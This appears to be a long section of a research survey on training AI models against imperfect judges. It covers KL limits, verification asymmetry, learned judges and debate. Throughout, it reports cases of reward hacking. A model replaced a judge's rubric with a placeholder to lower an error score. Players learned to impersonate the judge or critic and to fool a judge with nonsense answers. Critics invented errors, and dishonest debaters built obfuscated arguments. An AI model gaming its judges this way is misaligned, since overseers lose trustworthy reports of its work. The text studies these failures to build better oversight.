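Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate the useful amount of optimization to the amount of data behind the judge. In their model, each possible answer has a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given question makes a random share p of all answers relevant. The original player chooses among the relevant answers without regard to quality. The judge learns from M comparisons, each of which indicates which of two answers is better. If the trained player's KL divergence is at most K, its average quality exceeds the original player's by at most

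σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K follows from a general inequality. For any quantity f, the trained player's average of f is at most K plus the logarithm of the original player's average of e^f. Let f be t times an answer's quality above the mean, for some positive number t. Because the original player ignores quality, and quality is normal, its average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2). A gain of Δ must therefore satisfy

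t × Δ ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M comes from counting the answers the judge has information about. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average 2pM of these are relevant to a given question. The player can do no better than to pick the best of these relevant answers, or one that the comparisons never covered, which is average in expectation. A similar calculation shows that this yields at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

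Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and p is 0.001. Then 2pM is 600, and the useful KL budget is ln 601, or about 6.4 nats. That is equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,600 answers, and the gain is at most 3.6σ. With ten times as many comparisons, the useful budget rises to 8.7 nats and the maximum gain to 4.2σ.

The value of p is illustrative, because Aouad and colleagues do not estimate it. If p were 0.00001, the same 300,000 comparisons would support only 1.9 nats and a gain of 2.0σ. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same general form, but only if p × √(2M) is at least 4. With p = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, that quantity is about 0.8, so 3.6σ is an upper limit that may not be achievable.

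To test how the best achievable gain depends on data, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of true quality. It compared 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. A 4-billion-parameter player then wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the judges picked the best of n answers.

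The highest quality each judge could reach grew roughly with √(ln M), as the model predicts. This relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the comparisons had no errors, and about 95% to 96% when random noise changed about a third of them. For the smallest judge, ln M fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact form is uncertain. But growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse, which suggests that extra data brings sharply diminishing returns.

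The experiment selected among existing answers, including by reweighting them to imitate training with a KL penalty, but did not train a player. It also used the 70-billion-parameter model to find where each judge's quality peaked, so it shows how good the best stopping point is but doesn't show how a developer could find it.

Once the budget exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), the formula limits how much further quality can rise, but it doesn't predict that quality will fall. In the same model, quality can't fall if the judge scores every answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, because the player's expected score then equals its expected quality, and raising one raises the other. Quality can fall only if the judge's scores depart from what its data supports, for instance if it gives high scores to unfamiliar answers. Real judges often make such errors, as the curves measured by Gao, Schulman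 and Hilton show.

### Why some optimization beats none

Marklund and colleagues prove that even a score with very little information about true quality can be useful if it is optimized only to a limited degree. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". Their baseline is the best behavior for a player that knows nothing about its environment or about true quality, with ties broken at random. Suppose some of the tied options would actually turn out better than others. Then, for any amount of information above zero, there is a score carrying no more than that amount that gives a better expected result than the baseline under some limited degree of optimization.

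The proof constructs the score by adding independent random noise to a small multiple of true quality. At zero pressure, the rate at which quality rises with pressure is that multiple times the variance of true quality among the starting options. This rate is positive, so a little pressure must improve quality. The theorem shows only that a suitable imperfect score exists, and the improvement may be tiny.

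The same calculation applies to any fixed judge. As pressure increases from zero, quality initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and quality among the original player's answers to the same question. If the judge tends to give better answers higher scores, light optimization helps. In the example with 1% exploits, the covariance is 0.235, which is why a heavy penalty improved the player even though the judge gave exploits the highest scores.

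### Finding the stopping point

A developer can't tell from the score alone when to stop optimizing the player. Suppose that exploits made up 0.01% of the original player's answers instead of 1%, with poor answers replacing the rest. With a penalty weight of 1/3, the trained player would then write good answers 88% of the time instead of 11%. The right weight therefore depends on how common exploits are, but if they made up only 0.01% of the original player's answers, a sample of 1,000 would contain none about 90% of the time.

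The chi-squared guarantee gives developers one way to decide when to stop optimizing without checking the quality of the new answers. They can estimate the correlation from the original player's answers, then monitor the score and the divergence and stop when the guaranteed improvement peaks. This is safe if the estimate is right, but cautious. In the table's example, the peak comes at keeping the top 20% of answers. If the errors were normal and independent of quality, stopping there would improve quality by 1.26 standard deviations, while keeping the top 1% would improve it by 2.40, so the developer would give up almost half of the available improvement.

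Estimating the correlation also requires someone to assess the original answers correctly. This is easier than assessing heavily optimized answers, but human experts may still be unable to do it on the hardest tasks.

### What a limit gives up

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting a player's capabilities also limits its value. A KL limit restricts rare good answers as much as rare exploits. If the original player finds a brilliant solution once in a billion attempts, a player that always finds it has a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from the original. A limit of 10 nats would rule out that player, and also one that always uses an equally rare exploit.

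The quality of the starting model therefore matters a lot. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that a KL penalty can produce a strong language model from a flawed reward if the original model is good enough, and looks for other methods for tasks without such a starting point.

A wider capability gap could also weaken the protection. If the original player writes an exploit once in 10,000 answers, a player that always writes it has a divergence of 9.2 nats from the original player. The divergence is only 4.6 nats if a more capable original player writes the exploit once in 100 answers. A limit that was safe for one player may therefore be too loose for its successor, even with the same judge.

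Training against an imperfect judge doesn't have to make the answers worse, so the strongest version of the claim is false. Developers can optimize the player only lightly, and they can always keep the original player. The collapses Wang observed came from runs without a KL penalty, so they don't show that a limited run would have failed too.

However, exploitation may still be unavoidable if developers keep optimizing the player against a fixed judge. This matters more when they want the player to do something it rarely managed before training. If the original player already solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 4.6 nats are enough to make it succeed every time, which is within the useful budget in the example with 300,000 comparisons. A player that succeeds only once in a billion attempts would need 20.7 nats, more than three times that budget.

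## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

A judge may not need to be as capable as the player, because on some tasks checking an answer takes less ability than producing it. This difference is called verification asymmetry. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve but are trivial to check.

The table lists some tasks in rough order, starting with those where checking is easiest compared with solving.

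| Task | How to check an answer | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring a large number | Multiply the factors | Almost nothing |
| Formal proof | Have a program check every step | The formal statement may differ from the intended one |
| Code with tests | Run the tests | The program may fail on other inputs |
| Worked mathematics | Read each step | The reader may miss a subtle error |
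| Factual question | Recall the fact or look it up | The judge may not know the fact |
| Research plan or essay | Form an opinion of its merits | Experts may disagree, and the truth may take years to emerge |

### Checkers that no player can fool

A checker is sound if it never accepts an answer that violates its specification, the exact statement of what a correct answer must satisfy. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 attempts, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Even a very capable player can't make two wrong factors multiply to 8,051, so a wider capability gap doesn't help it fool the checker.

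A sound checker never accepts a wrong answer, so the share of answers it accepts equals the player's accuracy times the checker's true-positive rate. The player can raise that share only by giving more correct answers or by writing them in a form the checker recognizes.

However, this protection covers only what the specification requires. A checker that accepts any two whole numbers whose product is 8,051 will accept 1 and 8,051. *Specifications* (2024), a paper on making language-model systems easier to engineer, points out that verification may fail if the specification is ambiguous.

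Cunningham (2025) notes in *LLM verification* that mathematicians already use tools such as Lean to check proofs written by language models, and that programmers check code with unit tests. Lean checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. But if someone translates a theorem into that language incorrectly, a model can earn full marks by proving the wrong theorem.

Tests give a weaker guarantee because they cover only some inputs. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 0.7% chance of passing 500 randomly chosen tests, but if it fails on only one input in a million, the chance is 99.95%. If the tests never change, a player might also learn to write programs that recognize the test inputs and return the expected outputs.

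The software around a checker can have loopholes too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one language model rewrites another's instructions to raise a score. In one case, the score measured how closely a judge's ratings of code, from 1 to 5, matched reference ratings. The rewriting model replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge produced no ratings, so the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. This lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder. Its mechanical rule for choosing between rubrics worked as specified, but didn't require the judge to rate anything.

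### How well language models check answers

Most judges in this debate are not sound checkers. They are learned judges, which estimate whether an answer is correct. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how useful such estimates are. They define the generation–verification gap as

accuracy of the answers the judge keeps − accuracy of all the player's answers.

A positive gap means only that the judge's scores help pick out correct answers. Despite its name, the gap doesn't directly compare the ability to check with the ability to solve.

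In their main experiments, each model wrote 128 answers to each problem and judged them itself. On 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8%. Three smaller models from the same family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, gained nothing. Checking a Sudoku grid is easy in principle, but those models apparently couldn't do it reliably. Having answers that are easier to check than to produce therefore helps only if the judge can carry out the check.

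On factual questions, filtering hardly helped any of the four models, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this because a model that never learned a fact has little to check an answer against.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern with 37 models and nine sets of problems. Filtering helped more on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions that mainly required knowledge. It also helped relatively little with multiplying matrices. They say there is no shortcut to checking this task, but Freivalds' algorithm is one. To check whether A × B = C, a judge can pick a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. A wrong C fails this comparison at least half the time, so 20 repetitions miss it less than once in a million. For large matrices, this takes much less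 work than multiplying them. How easy a task is to check therefore depends partly on whether the judge knows the right method.

Facts are sometimes easier to check than the results of Song and colleagues suggest. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease. The models learned to recognize a correct answer before they could produce it. But after training on a changed version of a fact, they gave the new answer while still accepting the old one as correct.

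Results of this kind depend on which wrong answers the judge sees. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Training against a judge would tend to replace wrong answers like "Banana" with ones like "London".

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to open-ended frontier math problems and then checked their own work step by step. They judged a larger share of steps correctly than they wrote correctly, and the paper concludes that judges may not need to be as powerful as the models they check. However, a judge that accepted every step would be right about exactly the share of steps that were correct. The result therefore shows only that the models rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones, which is a low bar for a judge used to train a model that could learn to exploit it.

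### Better players make mistakes that are harder to catch

Song and colleagues, who also tested pairs of different models, report that the generation–verification gap shrinks as the player becomes more capable. They attribute this to errors becoming harder to detect, but a better player also leaves the judge fewer wrong answers to filter out. If the player is right 99% of the time, a perfect judge can raise accuracy by only one percentage point.

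*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates these effects by measuring how often judges reject wrong answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a stronger player. Neither player had been trained against the judge. The comparison used only problems that every player sometimes got wrong, so both players' wrong answers came from the same set of problems.

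Weaker players often contradicted themselves or made other visible mistakes. Stronger ones tended to make an error early and then reason consistently from it, so their solutions looked sound. These results are good evidence for part of the premise about the capability gap, but they don't show what happens once a player trains against the judge.

The judges in this study often checked an answer by solving the problem themselves, which limits how much they can benefit when checking is easier than solving. On hard problems, judges had made a mistake in their own solution in 39% of the cases where they rejected a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues also found that judges that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers, but extra ability helped little on the hardest problems.

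Similarity between player and judge causes a separate problem. Lu and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. This is a concern when developers use an earlier version of a model to judge its successor, so a judge from another model family may be a better choice.

### Training a player to be more convincing

A judge from another model family may still share the same weaknesses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, by a different Zhou, trained players against judges that see an answer but no answer key. It uses "verification asymmetry" in another sense, to mean that recognizing a plausible answer is easier than verifying that it is correct. A judge may therefore score plausibility, which training can increase without making answers more accurate.

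In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B judged its own answers to grade-school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. The answer format suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy at about 20%. In each training round, it wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, and its verdicts served as the reward.

Averaged over three runs, the judge accepted 94% of answers to the 1,319 test problems after training, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. In control runs, Zhou rewarded answers that exactly matched the answer key and changed nothing else. The difference between acceptance and accuracy then changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. The inflated scores therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from the training method.

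The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges that were not used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

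The panel's figure of 55% comes from the most favourable of the three runs. The average over all three was 65%.

Panels help less when the judges respond to the same features of an answer. Suppose half of a player's wrong answers look plausible, and each of two judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others. Each judge accepts half of all wrong answers. Both accept 41% of them, compared with 25% if their errors were unrelated. If the player learns to write only plausible wrong answers, both judges would accept 81% of them.

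Training against the panel didn't solve the problem either. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not improve. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

Exploitation was not universal, however. When Zhou repeated the main experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both player and judge, acceptance rose sharply in three runs but not in the other two. When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, its accuracy was 84%, and acceptance exceeded accuracy by only about 9 percentage points after training.

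### Making the judge answer first

Even when told to recompute the answer and reject the player's if uncertain, the judge accepted 71.9% of the trained player's wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the player's, and counted the player's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer in the sample.

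Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge's independence from the player's answer. Working out a solution before giving a verdict may also have helped, since the judge usually gave the score first. Hiding the player's answer from the judge altogether worked about as well. With the answer hidden, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones on the full test set.

Using these hidden-answer verdicts as the training reward prevented exploitation. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, but the player's accuracy stayed about the same.

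There is a simple reason why an independent judge can resist exploitation. Suppose the judge works out its own answer with no influence from the player's, and accepts only if the two match. If the player's answer is wrong, they can match only if the judge's answer is wrong too. Let s be the share of problems the judge solves among those the player gets wrong. The judge's false-positive rate, F, must then satisfy

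F ≤ 1 − s.

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when it worked them out, so the limit was 7%. The recomputing judge's rate was far higher, at 71.9%, which shows that the player's answers influenced its verdicts. If a judge could solve only 30% of the problems, the limit would be 70%, which would give little protection.

The limit also gets weaker as the player gets stronger, even if the judge stays the same. In the earlier example of a judge that could solve 60 of 100 problems, the limit is 57% for the weaker player but 100% for the stronger one, which gave wrong answers only to problems the judge couldn't solve.

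The actual false-positive rate can be much lower than the limit, because two wrong answers often differ. But training can remove some of this protection. An answer's expected score is the probability that the judge will give the same answer, so the player does best by predicting the judge's most common answer to each problem. If the judge gives the right answer to a problem 35% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, the player scores higher on average with that wrong answer. If the judge is right only 30% of the time but never gives any single wrong answer more than 5% of the time, the right answer scores highest. Training against an independent judge can therefore make a player more accurate than the judge, but only where the judge's mistakes are spread across enough different answers that the right one is still its most common.

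In a separate test, Zhou found that a weak judge can get worse when it first solves the problem itself. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and a judge chose among them without any training. Zhou compared how often the judge accepted its chosen programs with how often they passed hidden tests. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the judge, its acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 59 percentage points. Making it commit to its own solution first raised this gap to 64 points, because its solutions were mostly wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the same change reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points.

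Zhou's success on arithmetic is therefore weak evidence about judges that are less capable than the player. In that experiment, a judge that could solve 93% of the problems faced a player whose accuracy was about 20%. The limit of 1 − s doesn't apply to judges that can check an answer without solving the problem. For example, a judge that can't factor large numbers can still check two proposed factors by multiplying them.

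### Exploiting a judge that has the answer key

If a judge has the answer key, it only needs to decide whether two answers are equivalent. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that learned judges can fail even at this.

They first examined hand-written rules for comparing mathematical answers. More than 99% of the answers these rules accepted were correct, but on one difficult dataset they rejected about 22% of correct answers. Such rules can fail to recognize, for example, that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are equivalent. The rules also rejected more correct answers from stronger players, which made them less useful as a reward as players became more capable, but exploitation was not the cause.

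To recover some of the answers that the rules had rejected, Huang and colleagues added a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as a second judge for those answers only. A 7-billion-parameter player trained with both judges averaged 57.3% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for training with the rules alone.

They then trained the small judge further at comparing answers. This made it more accurate on ordinary examples, but after about 450 training steps, the player learned to exploit it. The player's rewards suddenly rose, while its answers got much worse according to GPT-4o, which served as the standard of correctness. Many of these answers were a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of nonsense.

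This failure happened because the judge behaved unpredictably when it was given text unlike an ordinary answer. The player's greater ability in mathematics explains little of it, since the judge had been given the correct answer. Even an easy check can therefore be exploited if a learned judge carries it out.

Before its extra training, the small judge showed no sign of being exploited, but in a separate test, near-empty answers such as isolated symbols fooled it 24% of the time. The researchers suspect that their player was too weak to find this weakness. If so, a stronger player might have exploited the same judge, as the capability-gap premise predicts, but they did not test one.

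Another judge, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to give a verdict without written reasoning, held up much better. The researchers tested 13 kinds of attack and present six as representative. None of those six fooled this judge more than 1.1% of the time. When the 7-billion-parameter player trained against it, the rewards stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o's verdicts. A judge smaller than the player thus avoided exploitation for the whole run, although it had the answer key and the run was finite.

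Huang and colleagues think written reasoning gives the player more opportunities to steer a judge's verdict. Zhou's finding that a judge should work out its own answer first can be consistent with this, because the verdict in Zhou's procedure depended on whether two answers matched, so the player had less chance to persuade the judge with its text.

### When there is no answer key

Many tasks have parts that rules can check and others that require judgment. In the system Wahi recommends, a language-model judge can reject a change that has passed the mechanical checks, but it can't approve one that has failed them. For a research plan, such checks could confirm that every cited paper exists and that the budget adds up, but not that the research question is worth asking.

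Cunningham predicts that people will attach checklists to documents to show that several language models have verified their accuracy, logic, originality and readability. Zhou's results suggest that such a checklist would be less informative once writers, or the models they use, start optimizing their writing to pass it.

Language models may be better at judging prose than at writing it. Davidson and colleagues note that models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it. They also note that such work is difficult to measure objectively, which makes it hard to tell how often a judge accepts bad writing or whether training has made this worse. The most convincing test of a research plan is to carry it out, which usually takes far more work than writing the plan.

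## Giving the judge an equally strong critic

A research plan is hard to judge partly because the judge has to find its weaknesses alone. Debate is a training method that gives this job to a second model, the critic, which is as capable as the player. The critic looks for a flaw in the player's answer, and the judge only has to decide whether the flaw is real. The judge can stay weak because the critic improves along with the player.

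Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this method in *AI safety via debate*. In their version, two models take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. For example, one model recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first model says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can check that last claim without knowing much about holidays.

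### The theoretical case

Irving and colleagues showed that if two debating models play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations can in principle settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If the judge only checks one model's answer, it can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

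Counting prime numbers is one of their examples. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰ (about a million). Suppose a player claims there are 82,026. The critic asks for separate counts of the primes in the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to 82,026, so at least one is wrong, and the critic picks a wrong one. The player then has to split that half the same way. After 20 splits, the dispute is about whether a single number is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and checked one number, although it could not have counted the primes itself.

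But the critic must be able to count the primes to know which half to challenge. This is easy up to 2²⁰, but up to 2²⁰⁰ the best known method takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer can perform. The 2018 theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both models have unlimited computing power.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) drops this assumption for the honest model. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest model can win the debate in roughly T × log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a problem that takes a million steps, that is about 20 million. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the work is, so a person could oversee the drafting of a long contract by reading a few sentences from it.

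This guarantee holds only if the honest model can write out its whole argument in a form that people could check, given enough time. It doesn't cover a model that reaches a good answer in some other way, or one whose full argument would be impossibly long.

A judge can also decide a debate after reading very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that if a circuit with s logic gates can answer a question, some debate settles it with the judge reading at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

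These theorems limit how much the judge has to do, but they don't cover a judge with exploitable errors. They represent human judgement as an oracle whose answers to small questions are correct by definition. A real judge gets some small questions wrong, and a dishonest player would try to steer the debate towards one of them.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

A dishonest player can also win by hiding its error from the critic. *Debate update* reports that Barnes and Christiano discovered this problem when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. The dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments, and Barnes and Christiano had no solution to them.

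Suppose a player argues for a false conclusion in 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither the player nor the critic can identify the wrong step. Even if the critic correctly judges the conclusion to be false, it can only challenge a step at random. In 99 debates out of 100, the judge examines a sound step and the player wins. The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument, because a correct argument with 100 steps would look the same.

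Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose different rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The critic estimates the probability that each step is true, and no longer has to find the wrong one. The player must then pick a step and claim that the critic's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. If neither model can find a flaw, the critic wins.

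In the example, the critic could give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The player doesn't know which step is wrong, so it can't show that any particular estimate is mistaken, and the false conclusion fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest critic with computing power comparable to a dishonest player's can win on average this way.

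However, some correct arguments fail too. If all 100 steps are true, each of the critic's estimates is off by only one percentage point. An error that small is hard to demonstrate, but together the estimates still make the conclusion look doubtful. The guarantee for honest players therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the steps hardly affect the conclusion. An argument with 100 independent pieces of evidence, any 60 of which would be enough, is stable.

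This answers the objection only in part. The new rules stop obfuscated arguments from earning rewards, but they also deny rewards to true answers that have no stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider that reasonable, since an argument that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements deserves suspicion. But they don't show how many important questions have stable arguments. An early version of their paper also defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version fixes this.

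### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic reduces exploitation during training. One Gemini model, given different prompts, acted as both player and critic. The player wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and the critic wrote a short critique of it. A fixed judge, which could solve about 66% of the problems itself, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The player's score was the share of votes accepting the answer, and the critic's was the share rejecting it.

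They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if the judge's verdicts always match the answer key and 0 if they are unrelated to it. With the symbols used earlier for accuracy (A), acceptance (P), the true-positive rate (T) and the false-positive rate (F), the definition is equivalent to

MCC = (T − F) × √(A(1 − A) / (P(1 − P))).

Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 630 of the correct answers and 90 of the 300 wrong ones, giving an MCC of 0.61. If the judge later accepts 690 correct answers and 240 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.33. Agreement with the answer key falls only from 84% to 75%, because a judge that accepts nearly everything is usually right when most answers are correct. The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers, so it detects exploitation by either side.

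| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell | Fell steadily |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak | Stable for much longer |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off | No judge |

Without a critic, the player's score kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. The player learned to include text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its answers did this by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the player trained with a critic, it still took mathematical shortcuts but didn't develop the same tricks.

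The critic raised peak accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points, about 45% of the difference between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the peak really was higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the lasting accuracy more important, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

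However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the critic. To keep training stable with two roles, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter. Only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. So after the same number of steps, the model had received much less training as a solver than the one without a critic. This could explain part of the delay in exploitation, though it less obviously explains the higher peak.

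Other ways of helping the judge failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of scoring one, the player exploited it faster. Making the player write its solution in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and worsened the later decline.

### A weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues made the judge less capable by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. It could then hardly solve the problems on its own. Without a critic, the player exploited this weaker judge faster than the original judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the player reply to the critique helped more. With both, the weaker judge's accuracy came close to the original judge's with a critic alone. The reply made no difference for the original judge.

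This is the most direct evidence that debate can make up for a weak judge. But when the player could not reply, the critic mostly bluffed, for example by inventing errors, and the judge often believed it. When the player could reply, it also used more forceful language, although the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. The same doubt about the amount of training applies here, because with three turns only about a third of each batch trained the first solution.

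### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic earns its reward from the judge too, so it has the same incentive to exploit the judge's errors. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favored long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will probably lead to exploitation of the judge unless developers restrict the participants.

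A critic that always wins makes training useless, because every solution, right or wrong, gets the same score of 0.

Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this, although the critic became more aggressive at 150 words and sometimes dominated. The limits also keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly. This is a serious drawback if more capable players make subtler mistakes, because the critic will need more words to explain them as longer critiques become more dangerous.

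Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a study by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a player and critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The player became more accurate, but the critic learned to convince the judge with baseless objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. This also happened, though more slowly, when the judge was the model that the player and critic started from, so closing the initial capability gap didn't prevent it.

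The difference may arise because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could solve before training. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), which left it room to improve. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find, so it can win more often only by inventing errors.

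The player's accuracy could rise even as the judge became less reliable because training depends on differences between scores. If a critic persuades the judge to reject 90% of correct solutions and 99% of wrong ones, correct solutions are still accepted ten times as often, and the player still learns to write them. So as long as correct solutions keep some advantage, a critic that exploits the judge does less harm to the answers than a player that does.

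### Which critics help

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which a critic helps. They didn't train any models. In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote and defended an answer, another copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. The critic could agree with the answer and got no reward for disagreeing. In the training experiments, by contrast, the critic earned more whenever the judge rejected an answer, even a correct one.

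The table compares the judge's macro-F1 with and without the critic. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct answers and wrong ones.

| Task | Player and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone (player, judge) | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 |
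| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |

The changes of +1.4 and −0.2 are too small to distinguish from zero. The first row's gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, the critic mainly helped the judge reject wrong answers. The false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before.

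The two pairings with the widest gap in problem-solving both benefited, so a wide gap doesn't by itself make debate fail. Elasky and colleagues found that success depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic made the judge less careful. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the judge verified the answer in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

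These conditions are a hypothesis, since they are based on only five pairings. Neither condition held in the same two pairings, so the data can't show whether the absence of just one would be enough to make debate fail. The grid puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the gap from that of the task.

Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference to the judge's verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment. Its judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with less trained ones, but it did about as well when it heard two advocates who never saw each other's arguments. The judge may have benefited mainly from hearing evidence for both sides, and little from the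 exchange itself.

### Does the critic need training?

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) by selecting among samples instead of training models. For each of 28 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every combination. The researchers could then calculate how accurate the chosen solutions would be if the player, the critic or both picked their best options.

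On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate. When the judge also read an ordinary critique, stronger selection made them more accurate. Adding a reply to the critique improved accuracy further on programming problems and grid puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques made no significant difference on average.

Preliminary training runs led Kenton and colleagues to the opposite conclusion. Critics that did not learn alongside the player worked no better than having no critic, and the researchers consider joint training essential. The two findings may be compatible, because selection handles each problem separately and can only pick from answers the player already writes, whereas training can find a trick that works on all problems, and a fixed critic might never learn to expose it. Kenton and colleagues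 also found that learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did.

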